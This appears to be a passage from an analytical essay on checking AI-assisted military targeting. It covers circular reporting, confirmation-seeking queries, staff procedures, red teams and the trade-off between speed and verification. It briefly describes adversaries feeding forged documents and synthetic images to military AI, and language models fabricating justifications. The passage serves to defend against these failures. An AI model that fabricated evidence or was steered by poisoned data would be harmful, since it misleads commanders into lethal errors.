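Staff can raise the probability by finding more reports that agree, but only if the reports have separate origins. Suppose the staff start with a 10% chance that the truck is a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a report four times as likely to appear if the truck is a launcher as if it isn't. This multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. Two more reports of the same strength, from people with their own access, bring the odds to 64 to 9, or 88%.

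If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the staff would have received them whether or not the truck was a launcher, so the odds stay at 4 to 9 and the probability at 31%. Most real cases fall between copied and independent reports. For example, two informants who live in the same village may have seen different things and then talked to each other.

Circular reporting occurs when one report travels by several routes and seems to confirm itself. An informant talks to an agency, the agency tells an ally, and the ally's summary comes back under the ally's name. AI adds more routes. If staff save a chatbot's summary in a database, the next search may find both the summary and the original, and another model may summarise the two together. Within a day, a commander could have five documents that all depend on one informant.

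The remedy is to count originators instead of documents. ODNI already requires the originator and a unique identifier in each endnote, so software could count them, as long as every summary keeps the identifiers of the reports it draws on. Without those identifiers, an analyst can look for shared errors. Two reports that misspell a village in the same way, or give the same wrong grid reference, probably have a common source.

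Reports from different original sources can still have the same cause. For example, a single inflatable launcher could fool a satellite, a drone and a passing farmer. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how adversaries could feed forged documents and synthetic images to military AI, which uses more open and commercial data as it grows.

Even a small risk of deception makes agreement between reports much weaker evidence. Suppose each of the three reports has an 80% chance of appearing if the truck is a launcher and a 20% chance if it isn't. If there is no launcher, all three would appear together by chance only 0.8% of the time. But if the enemy plants all three in 5% of the cases where there is no launcher, they would appear together in about 5.8% of those cases, and the probability of a launcher would drop from 88% to about 50%. A source that the enemy could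 not easily have reached may therefore be worth more than several more reports of the same kind.

### Fifteen thousand confirmations

Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, has described how a user can produce misleading agreement without enemy involvement. He became US Central Command's first adviser on AI in April 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* reports that he had also founded a start-up, Lovelace AI. He may therefore have a commercial interest in how armed forces use such tools.

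His example comes from an interview published on the night of the American midterm elections in November 2026. The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club relays it in an article from the Fars news agency. A member of the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm his suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong target.

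Iranian media have an obvious reason to publicise flaws in American targeting, and the article may not give Moore's exact words. But the example is valid whoever reports it. The system did what the user asked by finding items that fit and leaving out those that didn't, and it need not have invented anything to do so. According to the article, many of the 15,000 items could also go back to a single source or to a chain of inferences that depend on one another.

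An item is evidence for a suspicion only if it is more likely to turn up when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Pickups, phone calls and visitors turn up at ordinary houses too. The analyst can check by asking the system for the same kinds of items about ten other houses in the district. If it finds about 15,000 for each of them too, the number for the suspected house means almost nothing. If it finds only a few hundred for each, the difference needs explaining, though the cause might be a large family or a busy shop.

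The wording of the question also matters, because "Find evidence that this house is a command post" invites a one-sided answer. A better request is "List the possible uses of this house, the reports for and against each use, and who originated each report." The analyst can then ask what staff should expect to see if the house were a family home, and look for it.

For example, a drone could watch the house for a day. It might have a 90% chance of seeing children there if the house is a family home, and a 20% chance if it is a command post. Starting from 31%, a day without children would raise the probability of a command post to 78%. Seeing children would lower it to 9%, and the commander would also learn who might die in a strike. Because the drone's observation could count against the suspicion, it is more useful than thousands of observations that the system selected for agreeing with it.

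A chatbot asked for contrary evidence may supply it as readily as it supplies supporting evidence. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Staff therefore need to open the contrary items too, and it would help if someone who did not share the original suspicion asked for them.

### Procedures for commanders and staffs

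CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change. It does not propose a specific probability threshold. Setting one beforehand helps because an officer who wants to strike a target will find it easy to decide that 75% is enough. To keep staff from relaxing when a probability exceeds the threshold, a commander could still require a short check, for instance of the date of the newest evidence.

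CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* also proposes involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. This seems worth an afternoon of their time, because a commander who has watched a detector label a crane as a launcher will know to ask whether a reported launcher could be a crane.

Operators need preparation too. CSET calls for thorough operator training, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should consider how well a model fits into a team of people and machines, as well as how reliable it is. If he is right, a unit can't simply adopt a checking procedure that worked elsewhere, because its own staff may use the same screen differently.

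Staff also need enough time to check the machine's assessments. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. Ordering him to verify each one would have changed little if the targets kept coming at the same rate. Ten people who spend five minutes on each target can check 120 an hour. If the software proposes 1,000 an hour, the staff must either choose which ones to check or approve 880 unchecked. A headquarters could avoid this by approving no more targets than its staff can check.

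AI may tempt armed forces to cut the staff who would check its assessments. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds. The article argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. It also warns that cutting too much human expertise and redundancy could make a headquarters less resilient, and proposes a trial at one headquarters. When two officers know the same district, one may be the only person able to spot the other's mistake, even if keeping both may look wasteful in peacetime.

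A staff can use a red team, a person or group whose job is to argue against a plan, to check a machine's assessment. A red-team officer might ask what else the identified object could be, which single report would invalidate the conclusion if it were false, and what the enemy would do to make the staff believe the assessment. The officer needs enough rank or protection to keep raising unwelcome objections.

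In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes making human verification mandatory for lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. He also wants clear written procedures, reports after each operation on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI failure. Investigating every failure is probably too ambitious. The detector in the earlier example raised 198 false alarms among 10,000 vehicles, and no board could investigate them all. A board could instead investigate the failures that caused harm or nearly did, along with a random sample of the rest.

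Mackiewicz supports his case with a table of incidents that gives Lavender a "false-positive rate" of 10–20%. That term normally means the share of civilians whom a system marks by mistake, but the sample check that Abraham's sources described did not measure this.

CSET proposes that a "Responsible AI Officer" in each unit record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. A useful log would keep the output as the operator saw it, the evidence behind it, which items the operator opened, how long the decision took, and what the target turned out to be. The log would come too late to help with the decision at hand, but after a few hundred entries the staff could calculate a local error rate. They could not do so without a record of what the targets turned out to be.

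None of these proposals comes with a test of whether it reduces mistakes. The case for them rests on argument and on experience with accidents in other areas.

### What fits into seconds, minutes and hours

Quick checks should usually come first, even if they are crude. Suppose staff have an hour to check 100 assessments, 20 of them wrong. A full check of one assessment's sources takes three minutes and exposes nine errors in ten. Checking the date takes five seconds per assessment and, across all 100, exposes 8 of the 20 errors. If the staff do only full checks, they get through 20 assessments and find three or four errors. If they check all the dates first, they find 8 errors in just over eight minutes, and the 17 full checks that fit into the remaining time find about two more.

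The table orders the main checks by the time they need. "Reasoned" means that the case for a check rests on logic or arithmetic.

| Time | Check | What it can catch | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Look at the image before the machine's label appears | A label that doesn't fit what a person sees | Reasoned; the aircraft experiments had no comparison group |
| Seconds | Read the dates of the newest evidence and the last verification | A launcher that has left, a barracks that has closed | Reasoned |
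| Seconds | See how uncertain the machine is and whether its tests covered such conditions | A guess that looks like a finding | Reasoned; people do respond to claims about testing |
| Seconds | Have software confirm that each cited report exists | Invented references | Tested on web links, not on military files |
| Seconds | Have a second model watch for civilians | A person the crew has overlooked | One reported incident |
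| Minutes | Open the source behind the claim that matters most | A dropped qualifier, a misread report | Reasoned; tests show that such errors are common |
| Minutes | Count originators | Circular reporting | Reasoned |
| Minutes | Ask for contrary evidence and try the same query on other sites | A suspicion that the user supplied | Reasoned |
| Hours | Get a new image from a different kind of sensor | Decoys, unfamiliar views | Reasoned |
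| Hours | Have another analyst review a fixed target | Outdated records | Existing practice, with at least one serious failure |
| Hours | Check a random sample of recent outputs | An error rate worse than the supplier's | Established statistics, if the checkers can find the truth |

The incident with the second model comes from an interview with Manson on Texas Public Radio (2026). American forces were about to hit a target area when a farmer walked across the field. The AI spotted him very quickly, while people took about 40 seconds to notice him but still called off the strike in time. One anecdote can't establish how often such a model misses a civilian, but it suggests that the technology could be useful for alerting people to civilians before a strike. A false alarm only causes a short pause, so a commander can set the cut-off for alerts low and accept many false alarms.

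The failure in the table is the school at Minab. Former military leaders told Semafor that reviewers normally look again at planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images of the target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. Without it, looking again at the same outdated file would have done little to verify the target. A web search would have taken a minute or two and could have turned up the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

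If there isn't time to finish the checks, the assessment should go forward with a plain statement of what nobody has checked. A statement such as "Probably a launcher; image 20 minutes old; one source; no one has looked for other explanations" takes a few seconds to read. The commander may then choose a reversible action, such as following the truck.

### If the adversary will not wait

An obvious objection to these checks is that an enemy who acts while the staff are still counting the original sources behind an assessment will win. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command saying that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. If checking adds those hours back, an army may lose that advantage, and some of its soldiers may die as a result.

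For some decisions this is correct. If a launcher is about to fire on a crowded base, wrongly holding back may be as harmful as wrongly striking. The threshold for striking is then 50%, and at 95% confidence the commander should wait for a check only if the chance of losing the target is below about 5%. Against an incoming missile there may be no time for any human check. Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems from the 1980s, have a mode that operators can switch on to engage such missiles automatically. The checking has to come earlier, through tests and strict limits on when crews may use the mode. When it fell short in 2003, people died in Patriot accidents.

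Many other decisions are much less urgent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the American process for planning air missions takes 72 hours, which is ample time to look at a new satellite image while other staff arrange crews and fuel. They want AI to shorten the process, and it may well be able to. But if planners cut 72 hours to 12 without setting aside time for verification, staff will lose the spare time they used for checks, even though no one decided to drop them.

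Delivering intelligence faster can also leave time for checking. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, recalled that intercepts in Iraq took 16 hours to reach the people hunting a target until a redesign cut this to about a minute. With a ten-minute check added, the new process would still be about 87 times faster than the old one. Alexander, who was speaking at a software company's event, expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations eventually, but he thinks bad data will always be a problem and that trained people are best at detecting it.

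Central Command has made a similar case for its own tools. Its spokesman told Bloomberg that AI first screened the data in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The claim would be easier to assess if the command published how long analysts spent verifying each target.

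Speed may not bring victory. West Point's Modern War Institute warns in its *Modern War Journal* (2026) that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). After a month, 13,000 targets had been hit, and the war was still going on in November. This only weakly supports slower checks, because the war might have gone no better if each strike had taken longer. It does suggest that hitting a few hundred fewer targets would not have deprived the United States of a quick win.

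An enemy can also exploit a habit of striking quickly. If the enemy learns that a headquarters acts within a minute of an alarm, placing an inflatable launcher beside a clinic becomes a cheap and effective way to provoke a strike there. A headquarters that takes ten minutes to send a second sensor will sometimes let a real launcher escape, but it gives the enemy much less reason to place the decoy.
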